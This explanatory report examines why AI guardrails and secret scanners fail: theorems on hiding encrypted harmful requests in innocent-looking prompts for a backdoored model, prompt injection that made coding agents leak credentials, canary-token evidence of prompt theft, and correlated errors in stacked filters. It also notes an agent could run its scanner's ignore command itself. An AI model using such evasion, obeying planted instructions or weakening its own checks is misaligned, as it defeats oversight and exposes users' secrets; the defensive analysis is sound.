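A filter outside the model can be complete if its rule concerns only the form of a text, such as whether a reply contains a particular key. For rules about what a text means or leads to, several mathematical results show that nobody can build a fast, general-purpose filter that stops everything harmful in front of any model and still lets ordinary messages through. These results don't show how often a given filter will fail, and some accounts of them claim more than the proofs support.

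### A theorem about input filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a company that puts a filter in front of a model it doesn't trust. The company can send the model test prompts and read its answers, but can't look inside it. The filter has to run much faster than the model. Otherwise, they argue, the company could use the filter in place of the model, and would also have to make the filter safe.

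A filter that rejected every prompt would stop all the harmful ones, so the theorem also requires the filter to accept nearly all prompts from an innocent prompt generator. This is a simple program that produces prompts to which the model gives harmless answers. For the furniture shop, these might be realistic questions about orders and deliveries.

By the theorem, for any innocent generator whose prompts are varied enough, there is a harmful generator that runs about as fast and a model that gives harmful answers to the harmful generator's prompts. No filter that runs much faster than this model can tell the two generators' prompts apart, so such a filter will accept nearly all the harmful prompts if it accepts the innocent ones.

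### How the proof works

The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a long calculation. Using more computers doesn't make the calculation much faster, because each step needs the result of the one before. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the sender multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and publishes *n* with a starting number *r*. The solution is

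r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring *r* a total of *t* times and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*.

If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, then *n* = 77. Someone who knows only the published numbers squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender, who knows *p* and *q*, can instead divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. This shortcut saves little here, and anyone can factor 77. But if the primes have hundreds of digits and the puzzle takes a trillion squarings, the sender still needs only a few thousand multiplications.

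The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. The innocent generator makes random choices as it writes, such as whether to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". If its prompts are varied enough, these choices can carry a long string of random bits.
2. The harmful generator writes in the same way but takes its choices from a string containing a puzzle and a harmful request, which it has encrypted with the puzzle's solution. The string looks random, so the prompt looks ordinary.
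3. Ball and colleagues design a model that works out the string from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If the model finds no hidden request, it answers the prompt normally.
4. A fast filter that could tell the two kinds of prompt apart would have learned something about the puzzle's solution without doing the squarings. This contradicts the assumption that only someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut.

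The first step works only if the innocent prompts are varied. If the shop let customers choose from only six questions, each choice would carry less than three bits, which is too little to encode a puzzle.

Nobody has proved the assumption in the fourth step, but cryptographers have studied this kind of calculation for decades and believe it has no such shortcut. A powerful enough quantum computer would break this version of the puzzle. Newer versions may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those versions.

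### What the theorem leaves open

Unlike a normal chatbot, the model in the proof is designed to find and obey hidden requests, and in the full version of the proof it has a set of harmful requests to check its decrypted message against. The theorem therefore shows that no vendor can truthfully guarantee that a fast filter will work in front of every model a customer might choose, but not that the filter on any particular commercial chatbot must fail. Testing the model with ordinary questions wouldn't solve this, because the model in the proof answers nearly all innocent prompts exactly as a normal one would.

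Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived but argue that such results often give early warning of real attacks. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a type of flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, though one example can't show how often theoretical flaws turn into real ones. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) gives more direct evidence that limited computing power can make filters fail. It reports that attackers could exploit the gap in resources between filter and model in four commercial chat services, where nobody had modified the models to make the attacks possible.

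Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes more broadly that any filter-based system will always have jailbreaks if developers devote less computation to safety than to capability. The formal theorem shows only that a model with this weakness exists, not that every model has it. It also requires a much larger gap in speed than "less computation" suggests.

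If solving the puzzle takes *t* steps, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε, where ε is a number below 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. If ε were 0.5 and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the limit would be around a million steps, a millionth of what the model needs. The theorem wouldn't cover a filter that always used a quarter of the model's running time, or a judge that is the assistant's own model called a second time, as NVIDIA's toolkit allows.

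Two further theorems by Ball and colleagues do cover such powerful filters. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In the other, the model has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a request that only the model can read. In both cases, a filter can't recognise the hidden requests unless it can break standard encryption. These theorems assume less about cryptography but require a more hostile model, one that actively helps certain users. That possibility matters to a company that installs a model from a source it distrusts, but is less relevant to the furniture shop, whose model's developer is also trying to prevent jailbreaks.

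Ball and colleagues show that rewording prompts instead of rejecting them can also fail, if someone can hide a statistical mark, called a watermark, in text so that it survives the rewording. This result also assumes a specially built model that shares a key with the attacker, and no one yet knows how to make a watermark that provably survives all the relevant changes.

None of these theorems covers a filter that can read the model's internal calculations, as Anthropic's linear probes do. The special model has to decode the hidden request before it can answer, so at some point its calculations must contain the request. This doesn't prove that a probe would detect the request, but the proof gives no reason to think that a probe couldn't.

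An ordinary output filter might also stop this model. Although the harmful request is hidden, the model gives the same answer it would give if the user had asked openly. If the answer contained the shop's database key, a simple search for the key would find it.

### When harm is hard to judge

Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters holds even if the filter sees both the prompt and the answer and runs for longer than the model. But it applies only in settings where harm is hard to judge.

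It represents harm with a "harmfulness oracle", a function that scores every answer, from zero for a harmless answer upwards. The oracle stands for what would happen if someone acted on the answer. The filter may have been trained on examples of harmful and harmless answers, but it can't query the oracle about a new one. Ball and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes a complicated cost-cutting plan for a business, with some subtle recommendations that would exclude certain kinds of client. A reader might approve the plan without noticing this.

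The theorem applies to any model with sufficiently varied outputs. For each such model, there is a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. The proof uses the same idea as before, but hides the puzzle in the answer. Creating a puzzle is quick, so the second model runs about as fast as the first. Solving the puzzle can take so long that a filter with far more time than the model would still fail.

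The proof constructs its own measure of harm as well as the model. It counts an answer as harmful if the solution to the answer's hidden puzzle reveals something harmful, which would be a strange definition for a shop or a government to adopt. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore matters most for advice whose consequences are hard to predict and least for answers that break a simple written rule.

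Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime has to understand the answer, so it can't be locked in a puzzle that would take a thousand years to solve. A good filter should usually be able to read any answer that an amateur can, unless the amateur has information that the filter lacks.

### Rules that no program can always apply

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) base a proof on this exception. Suppose the shop's filter allows "Your sofa arrives on Tuesday" and blocks any reply that conveys the database password. A customer could have given the model a code in which the sofa sentence stands for the password, and a filter that sees only the reply can't tell whether such a code is in use. Some reversible code will connect any allowed reply with any blocked one, so a filter that has to rule out every possible code must block all replies, and a filter that doesn't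 might as well allow them all.

This result holds even for short replies, but it assumes that the model can follow any code the user gives it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models at the time often couldn't. They also say that the proof doesn't apply to a filter that checks the prompt and the reply together, since the prompt may contain the code. Anthropic's exchange classifier checks both, although it might still fail to recognise the code.

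Checking the prompt can be difficult too, because the prompt may contain a program, and a filter can't always work out what a program will do. Glukhov and colleagues use Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of what programs compute, such as whether a program ever gives a certain answer. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no method can correctly decide from the code of every possible program whether it has the property, even with unlimited time and memory. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

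For example, a program could check the odd numbers one by one and delete the shop's order database if it finds one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. The even number 6 has this property, since 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Mathematicians have never found an odd number that does, and they haven't proved that none exists, so nobody currently knows whether the program would ever delete the database. Someone may settle this case one day, but no single method can determine for every program whether it would ever delete the database.

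Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) turn this into a general test in their preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model can produce every possible text, a perfect output filter exists if and only if the rule it enforces is decidable, meaning that some program can always tell whether a text breaks the rule. Such a program can serve as the filter, and any perfect filter is itself such a program because its verdicts show whether each text breaks the rule.

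If the rule is undecidable, every filter gets infinitely many texts wrong, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts. A filter could still be right about almost every message it receives, because an infinite set of mistakes can be sparse. There are infinitely many powers of ten, for example, but only seven among the first million whole numbers. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. A low average is only limited reassurance, though, because an adaptive attacker looks for the texts a filter gets wrong.

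They recommend that a rule about meaning or effects specify how many errors it tolerates, in what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. This is more useful than requiring that a system "never" produce something harmful, because an operator can test whether a filter meets the stated limit. They also find that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions if it sees each action of a running program and can block that action before it happens. In the example above, the monitor would let the search for odd numbers continue but stop the program if it tried to delete the database.

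Strictly speaking, undecidability isn't a problem for a chatbot with a limit on the length of its replies, because there are only finitely many possible replies and in principle someone could list the right verdict for each. But even with an alphabet of only 100 characters, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of exactly 1,000 characters, so no one could store the list. Ball and colleagues' theorems are useful here because they concern how much time a filter needs, not just whether a perfect one exists.

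In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a much broader claim, announcing a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent set of mathematical rules of a certain kind can prove every true statement about numbers.

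The proof doesn't seem to establish the claim. The statement it shows to be unprovable is about the length of the programs that could output a given prompt. Deciding whether to block the prompt doesn't require this information. The proof also uses a procedure that goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes that a program can identify them. And the claim can't be true of every rule, because a filter can perfectly enforce a ban on prompts containing the word "refund".

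Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against them and prepare to recover quickly when one succeeds. This advice is sensible even without the argument from Gödel, because the measured results for keyword filters and classifiers support it.

### What this means for secret scanning

Matching a known key format is easy, and none of these theorems changes that. A scanner can check a text for GitLab's "glpat-" tokens in one pass and always get a definite answer. Amer and colleagues give rules like this, which a regular expression can describe, as an example of what a filter can enforce perfectly.

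A scanner can determine perfectly whether text matches a pattern, but not whether the matching string is a working credential. More computing power wouldn't necessarily help, because whether a string opens a database depends on the database. Missing rules and missing information explain the many secrets that scanners missed in Basak and colleagues' comparison better than any theorem about filters does.

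Accidental leaks are also easier to catch. The proofs assume that someone is deliberately hiding a message, but a developer who forgets to remove a key leaves it in its usual form. A dishonest employee could get a key past the scanner by encrypting it before committing it, because well-encrypted data looks random to anyone without the decryption key. This wouldn't require a time-lock puzzle or a special model.

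Deciding whether arbitrary text conveys a secret is much harder, because the answer depends on what the reader knows. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that replies can reveal a secret they never state, and that automated judges looking for it in the wording miss much of this leakage. This is another reason for the shop to follow OWASP's advice and keep the database key out of the model's input.

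## What changes when secret scanning is moved to runtime?

A secret scanner that runs while people use an AI system can catch keys that never reach a repository. Like a build-time scanner, it works best when someone carelessly exposes a key in its usual form. But at runtime the scanner may also have to check text from a model that is following an attacker's instructions, and the attacker can ask the model to write the key in a form that no pattern matches.

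### Keys that never reach a repository

Suppose the furniture shop's developer asks a coding agent to find out why the order lookup has stopped working. The agent runs on the developer's computer, but its language model runs on another company's servers, so anything the model reads must be sent there. The developer pastes in an error message that includes the database password. The agent opens a settings file that contains the same password, then runs a command that prints the program's configuration, including the password. The developer then commits one corrected line, which contains no secret.

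A repository scanner will find nothing, although the model's provider has received the password at least three times. The number is probably higher, because coding tools usually resend the earlier conversation with each request.

Help Net Security's *Product showcase*, an article promoting a GitGuardian product, argues for scanning prompts and agents' actions because the provider may log or cache a key once it enters the conversation. It cites GitGuardian's count of secrets on public GitHub as evidence, but that count doesn't measure how many keys leak through prompts.

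### Before the prompt, before the tool and after it

GitGuardian has connected its scanner, ggshield, to Cursor, Claude Code and Visual Studio Code with GitHub Copilot. The scanner checks for secrets at three of their hooks, which are points where a coding tool pauses to let another program run.

Before a prompt leaves the developer's computer, ggshield scans what the developer typed. If it finds a secret, it blocks the prompt and tells the developer to remove it. This is the closest equivalent to push protection, because the secret is still on the developer's computer. The developer also loses little by removing it, since an error message is usually just as useful to the model without the password.

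Before the agent uses a tool, ggshield also scans the command, file read or MCP call and can block it. How much this helps depends on where the key is. If the key is in a file, the scanner can find it before the agent reads the file, so the model never receives it. If the model has written a command containing the key, the model's provider must already have it. Blocking the command can then only stop the key from spreading further, for example to the company that runs an MCP server.

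After the tool has run, ggshield scans the output but can only send a desktop notification. This check is needed because a harmless-looking command can print a secret. The command that prints the configuration contains no password, so the earlier check has nothing to match. GitGuardian says it doesn't block at this stage because the action has already happened. The command has run, but its output hasn't yet reached the model, and a tool that allowed it could hold the output back. As things stand, a developer who gets the notification should assume that the provider has the key, and revoke it.

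This makes protection weakest against the leaks that developers are least likely to foresee, because they can read what they paste into a prompt but often don't know what a command will print.

The hooks use GitGuardian's existing detection engine, which covers more than 500 types of secret, so they probably miss much the same kinds of secret as its other scans. A password like "walnut22" is no easier to recognise in a prompt than in a commit. Apiiro studied Claude Code settings files containing secrets that came from the sort of commands a hook has to check, and Gitleaks and TruffleHog each missed around half of those files.

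A developer can dismiss a false alarm by telling ggshield to ignore its last finding. The exception also applies to future scans, so a hasty decision during a chat could weaken a later check on a commit. Teams should let only people add exceptions, since an agent that can run commands may be able to run the ignore command itself.

### The scan in GitHub's cloud agent

GitHub runs a narrower secret scan on its Copilot cloud agent's code. It is on by default and doesn't require a paid security licence, but customers can turn it off. A session log records what the checks found and what the agent did about it.

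This is still a build-time scan, even though it runs during the agent's session. It looks for keys in the finished code, while GitGuardian's hooks look for keys in what the agent reads and does as it works. GitHub relies on restricting the agent's internet access to prevent leaks by the agent itself. It also removes hidden text from issues and comments before the agent reads them, and requires a person to review and merge the agent's work.

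### Blocking, redacting and replacing

A runtime scanner that finds a key can block the message, redact the key or replace it with a placeholder. Redaction replaces every secret with the same mark. A placeholder gives each secret its own label, and a program on the developer's computer keeps a private list matching labels to secrets.

| Response | What the model receives | What happens to the task |
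|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Nothing, until someone removes the key | The work stops |
| Redaction | The text, with the same mark for every secret | The work continues, but the model can't tell secrets apart or use them |
| Placeholder | The text, with a different label for each secret | The work continues, and the local program can put the real keys back when a command needs them |

Blocking works well when a developer is at the keyboard and can delete the key and try again in a few seconds. It works much less well for an agent running overnight, because one false alarm could leave the job unfinished until morning.

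Redaction lets the agent carry on, but it can hide the problem the agent is trying to solve. Suppose the shop's website and warehouse system should use the same database key, but someone has given the warehouse an old one. After redaction, both settings read "REMOVED", so they look identical. With placeholders, they read "KEY_1" and "KEY_2", which shows that they differ. Neither method helps if the fault is inside the key, such as a missing last character. Redaction also creates a new risk. If the agent rewrites the settings file from the redacted text, it will replace a working key with "REMOVED".

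Placeholders avoid this if the local program puts the real keys back whenever the agent writes a file or runs a command. The program then has to scan the command's output and replace any keys with placeholders again. It may not recognise a key that appears in an altered form, such as part of an encoded web address.

The labels should be random or simply numbered. Calculating them from the secrets with a public formula would conveniently give the same password the same label every time, but it would also let anyone who received a label try likely passwords in the formula until one matched. If a password consists of one of 50,000 common words followed by two digits, there are only 50,000 × 100 = 5 million possibilities, which a computer can check in seconds.

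False alarms also have different effects. A developer notices a blocked prompt immediately, but may not notice that the scanner has redacted something harmless. The scanner can mistake a commit ID for a key because both look random. If it redacts the ID of the commit that broke the order lookup, an agent looking for that change can't do much.

### The Dragos experiment

Removing secrets from a prompt before it leaves the organisation matters most if the companies that handle the prompt can't keep it private. Dragos, a security company, used canary tokens (fake credentials) to test whether they can.

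Canary tokens were already in use elsewhere. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes putting them on a small group of decoy servers, in files that seem to hold real cloud credentials. When a thief tries one on AWS, it sets off an alert, and the server's records show the IP address of whoever took it. Canary tokens also work at build time, and tl;dr sec lists a free tool that plants fake AWS credentials to detect attacks on the systems that build and release software.

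Dragos used canary tokens on a much larger scale. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026), the company's chief research officer, reports that the team he led put the tokens in two million prompts and found three breached providers, stolen prompts and privacy settings that had been ignored.

The team sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. In *Dragos*, Cornelißen (2026) lists the bait as AWS keys, host names, web addresses and passwords that existed nowhere else. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the AWS keys belonged to an empty account, so a thief could log in but would find nothing worth taking. Each secret went to one provider in one request, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica. When someone used a key, the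 team could therefore tell which prompt that person had seen.

A prompt may pass through several companies. Many developers use a router such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models through one connection and sends each request to a company that runs the chosen model. That company may pass the request on to another. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that Dragos mapped about 2,000 routes and hundreds of them included a system the team couldn't identify.

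The most serious finding was that attackers had copied prompts at three or more companies hosting the models. In the worst case, they took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the attackers tested some keys within hours, then used them for tens of thousands of requests to AWS. They searched for stored files and more credentials, tried to switch on AI models, and added their own user accounts to keep their access. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew it had been breached until Dragos told them.

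Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Some resellers could read and keep customers' prompts using ordinary logging features. Dragos traced this by sending the same request for the same model through different resellers and watching which copies of the bait someone later used.

The team also found that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory had visited the planted web addresses. According to UA.News, this happened with more than half of the requests sent to the laboratory's models from July to October, and with about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or "zero data retention", a setting meant to prevent routine storage. The marked requests may have taken different routes, so the higher share doesn't mean that the setting made matters worse. Choosing an American host didn't always help, because some were reselling the laboratory's models.

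A login with a stolen key shows that someone read the prompt and tried to exploit it. A visit to a web address is weaker evidence, because an automated system might open a link as soon as the prompt arrives and store nothing. But Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after Dragos sent it, so somebody must have kept at least the address.

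Techno-Science also points out that the study doesn't show that all AI providers disclose conversations. Nor does it give a rate of theft. Two hundred keys are only one in 10,000 of the prompts, but a thief may copy far more keys than they try. Suppose a thief tries 1% of the keys they copy. If the stolen prompts include *n* canary keys, the chance that at least one gives the thief away is

1 − 0.99^*n*

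The probability is 1% for one key, 63% for 100 keys and over 99% for 500. So a company that plants three canary tokens and gets no alerts has learned very little about whether its prompts are safe.

Dragos sells security products, but other companies' responses support its findings. OpenRouter reports in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (connections to particular models), some of them as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems and is adapting the canary tests to run continuously.

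Three companies described different failures in their incident notices. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports that an attacker broke into one of Phala's servers, while Novita sent some requests to another company because of a routing mistake. At Together AI, an AI coding agent had exposed a credential for a GitHub repository, which let an outsider download stored prompts from June and July. That one credential exposed whatever customers had put in those prompts. ENTER.CO says OpenRouter removed these three companies, but OpenRouter had not named any by 1 December.

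### What removing secrets from prompts would achieve

A zero-retention setting works only if every company that handles the prompt respects it. Moore told Cybernews that the setting "only binds the first hop". Removing the key from the prompt before it leaves the developer's computer works no matter who handles the prompt afterwards.

Where the secret is removed also matters. Moore found that a provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, which suggests that the attackers were copying prompts as they entered the provider's system. A filter just in front of the model would have run too late to protect those prompts. Under30CEO relays the advice to turn on secret filtering where providers offer it. This can still protect a key from companies further along the route, but not from a thief who reads the prompt before it is filtered.

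AWS keys have a recognisable format, so a filter on the sender's side would probably have removed the keys the attackers used most. Passwords are harder for a filter to find, and at least one attacker collected those too. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* advises companies to remove known key formats but warns that this won't catch sensitive data that doesn't look like a key. The filter would still let through the shop's source code and its customers' complaints. The magazine also recommends replacing any secrets that went through third-party AI hosts since July.

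Canary tokens and filters can conflict. If the shop plants a fake AWS key in its agent's files to detect stolen prompts, a good filter will remove the fake key along with the real ones. The shop could exempt the fake key from the filter, or it could leave the filter unchanged. Any use of the fake key would then show that an unchanged filter had failed or that the key had leaked by another route.

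### When an opponent chooses the form

Dragos's bait was in plain view, like a key that a developer pastes by accident. Secrets are much harder for a scanner to catch when an attacker has influenced what the agent writes.

A coding agent reads text written by strangers, such as bug reports, web pages and comments on proposed changes. If the agent follows an instruction planted in that text, the attacker decides which secret it looks for and how it writes the secret down. In the SaTML competition, attackers got past filters that could check for the exact secret. A general secret scanner has less to work with, usually only a list of secret formats.

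SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) quotes a rule from Rich Harang of Nvidia: "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it." Placeholders hide the key from the model, but if the local program puts the real key into every command that contains "KEY_1", an attacker who controls the command can use the key without knowing it. The program should therefore restore a key only for the service it belongs to, and the shop would also have to limit what the key allows.

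In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan disclosed that planted instructions could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. GitHub's agent was vulnerable despite three layers of runtime protection. All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the problem critical and barred its agent from using one tool. Google added protective instructions to its agent's system prompt. GitHub paid the researchers $500 and classified the problem as a known architectural limitation.

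Guan argues convincingly that Anthropic's and Google's changes leave the main weakness in place, because the agents still have more access than they need. Google's new instructions are more text for the model to weigh against the attacker's text, and removing one tool leaves other routes open. GitHub's answer is at least realistic about what filters can do, although GitHub's prior knowledge of the limitation doesn't protect the customer's key. A longer list of key formats won't make an agent safe if it holds secrets and powerful tools in the same place where it reads untrusted text.

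Air Force Times' *Military experts warn security hole in most AI chatbots can sow chaos* (2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit Security, says in the same article that organisations can't fully prevent such attacks and should limit their impact by restricting what an assistant can reach.

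A runtime scanner's records can hide this weakness. Suppose the shop's agent exposes keys by accident 200 times in a year, and attackers make it reveal a key twice. The scanner catches 180 of the accidents and neither attack. Its overall catch rate of 89% (180 out of 202) would look respectable, but the shop couldn't calculate even that rate, because the scanner doesn't record what it misses. To find out how well the scanner stops attackers, the shop would have to hire people to attack it.

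A secret scanner's reliability therefore depends more on the threat than on when it runs. Scanning prompts can be as reliable as scanning commits when a developer has pasted in a key with a standard prefix by mistake. If a dishonest employee encrypts the key first, a commit scanner is as weak as any output filter. Moving the scanner to runtime allows it to check more text, but its patterns are still reliable only if nobody is trying to get a key past them.

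## How much protection do stacked filters add?

A second filter usually adds some protection, but less than its own miss rate suggests. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. Guardrails tend to miss the same attacks, so the real figure can be several times higher. Each extra filter also blocks more harmless messages. Someone who can try hundreds of times will probably get past a stack that stops 99% of attempts.

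### When miss rates multiply

Suppose the furniture shop puts two filters in front of its assistant, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the filters' misses are unrelated, the second will miss 10% of the attacks that got past the first, which is 1% of the total. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters that check the same messages. The share of attacks that gets past both is

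p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation of the misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both filters miss exactly the same attacks. With two miss rates of 10%, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09.

| Correlation of misses | Attacks that get past both filters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
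| 1 | 10% |

When the two filters' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second filter stops nearly half of the attacks that get past the first. But more than five times as many attacks get past both filters as the shop would have expected if it had assumed the misses were unrelated.

The possible error grows with the number of layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, this happens 10% of the time, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. They argue that researchers should therefore often prefer a method that fails in different cases, even if it fails more often. For the shop, a second filter that misses 30% of attacks, independently of the first, would let 3% through in total, while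 one that misses only 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, would let 5.5% through.

Two filters' combined miss rate is sometimes close to the product of their separate miss rates. If Gitleaks' and TruffleHog's misses in Apiiro's study had been unrelated, about 238 of the 1,122 files would have gotten past both scanners. Only 215 did, so the misses were slightly negatively correlated. The two scanners have different rules, and the developers who leaked the passwords weren't trying to get past either of them.

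### What the second filter blocks by mistake

If each of the shop's two filters wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and these errors are independent, then 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of harmless messages pass both filters. Together the filters flag the other 1.99%.

The shop receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. One filter blocks 90 attacks and 999 harmless messages. Two independent filters block 99 attacks and 1,988 harmless messages, so the second filter stops nine more attacks a day but also blocks 989 more messages from ordinary customers.

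When two filters wrongly flag many of the same messages, adding the second blocks fewer additional harmless messages. If the correlation were 0.5 for both kinds of error, the second filter would block about 495 more harmless messages a day, but it would also stop only four or five more attacks.

The shop could instead block a message only when both filters flag it. If the filters' errors are independent, it would then wrongly block about ten messages a day, but 19% of attacks would get through. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers work partly like this, so their second stage can't catch an attack that the first missed. Before buying a "two-layer" guardrail, the shop should find out whether the second layer is meant to reduce missed attacks or false alarms.

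### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

Prompt injection attacks succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten attempts, according to results that AI developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be only about 7%, which sounds much less worrying. Newer models may resist better, but their results will also depend on how many attempts attackers get.

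Limits on attempts are therefore part of the defence. If the shop suspends an account after five blocked messages, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 5% chance of succeeding before the suspension. They would need 60 accounts to make 300 attempts, so the protection depends heavily on how hard it is to open new accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, lists user monitoring as a safeguard because it helps developers end service for malicious users. It also notes that enforcement can hinder useful safety research and that some misuse is hard to detect.

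Suspensions can affect honest customers too. False alarms probably cluster, because a customer whose problem involves a blocked word may use it in every message. If false alarms were independent, only about one in 27,000 customers who sent 20 messages would set off five, so the actual share is probably higher. The shop should have a person review the messages before making a suspension permanent.

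### Why guardrails miss the same attacks

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) draws on the nuclear safety principle that layers of protection must be independent, so that one cause can't defeat several at once. For example, a backup pump is of little use if the same flood stops both pumps.

A common reason guardrails miss the same attacks is shared training data. Two classifiers trained on the same public collection of attacks will probably both be weak against attacks it leaves out. Another reason is a shared base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models both get a test question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. This is more common if the models have the same developer or architecture, or are similar in size. Two closely related Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of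 the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more when both were wrong, so replacing both layers with better models may leave them less independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how this limits the value of a vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't show which model to trust.

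Neither the 97% nor the 87% is an estimate of ρ, because both come from exam questions rather than attacks, and a guardrail usually has only two possible verdicts. They are still a good reason to doubt that a second judge from the same family of models is independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes a similar argument about software, where a company might use one kind of model to write, defend and test its code. If the shop checks messages with the assistant's own model, a trick that works on the assistant may well work on the check.

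Even very different filters may have to classify the same text. If an injected instruction looks like an ordinary request, any layer that reads only that text will have little evidence that it is an attack.

Mixing different kinds of filter should help, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares two very different classifiers and finds that 23% of their errors overlapped on one test set. It concludes that they fail on separate inputs, which is too strong. If each classifier misjudged 10% of the messages and their errors were independent, both would misjudge 1% and at least one would misjudge 19%, an overlap of about 5%. At the same error rates, an overlap of 23% would mean a correlation of about 0.3. The two would still be well worth combining, since both would be wrong on less than 4% of the messages.

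### One check on the prompt and another on the reply

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) measured how much a check on the reply adds to a check on the prompt. Jev is a model that returns a probability instead of text, here the probability that a text is harmful. The study used it to check the prompts and replies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 970 test prompts. Of these, 720 were labeled harmful, and 250 were harmless prompts from a test for excessive caution, such as a question about how to choke an opponent in judo.

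Cognetti and Krishnamachari compared three arrangements. In the first, the model worked alone. In the second, Jev blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more. In the third, Jev blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and let through those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the model wrote a reply, and Jev then blocked the reply if it scored 0.5 or more. They also used the recorded scores to work out how the third arrangement would have done without the check on replies.

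| Arrangement | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Prompt check | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Looser prompt check, no reply check | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Looser prompt check with reply check | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The counts at each stage of the third arrangement show that the looser prompt check cut wrongful refusals from 10.8% to 1.6%, and the reply check then raised them to 4.0%.

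| Stage | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Jev blocked the prompt | 661 | 1 |
| The model refused | 12 | 3 |
| Jev checked the reply | 36 | 43 |
| Jev blocked the reply | 7 | 6 |
| The user got an answer | 40 | 240 |

The prompt check provided nearly all the protection. The reply check blocked 19% of the replies it received to harmful prompts and 14% of those to harmless prompts, so it barely distinguished between them. These are small numbers, but the result isn't surprising. The reply check used the same model as the prompt check, received only the cases that were difficult for the prompt check, and wasn't given the prompt behind each reply.

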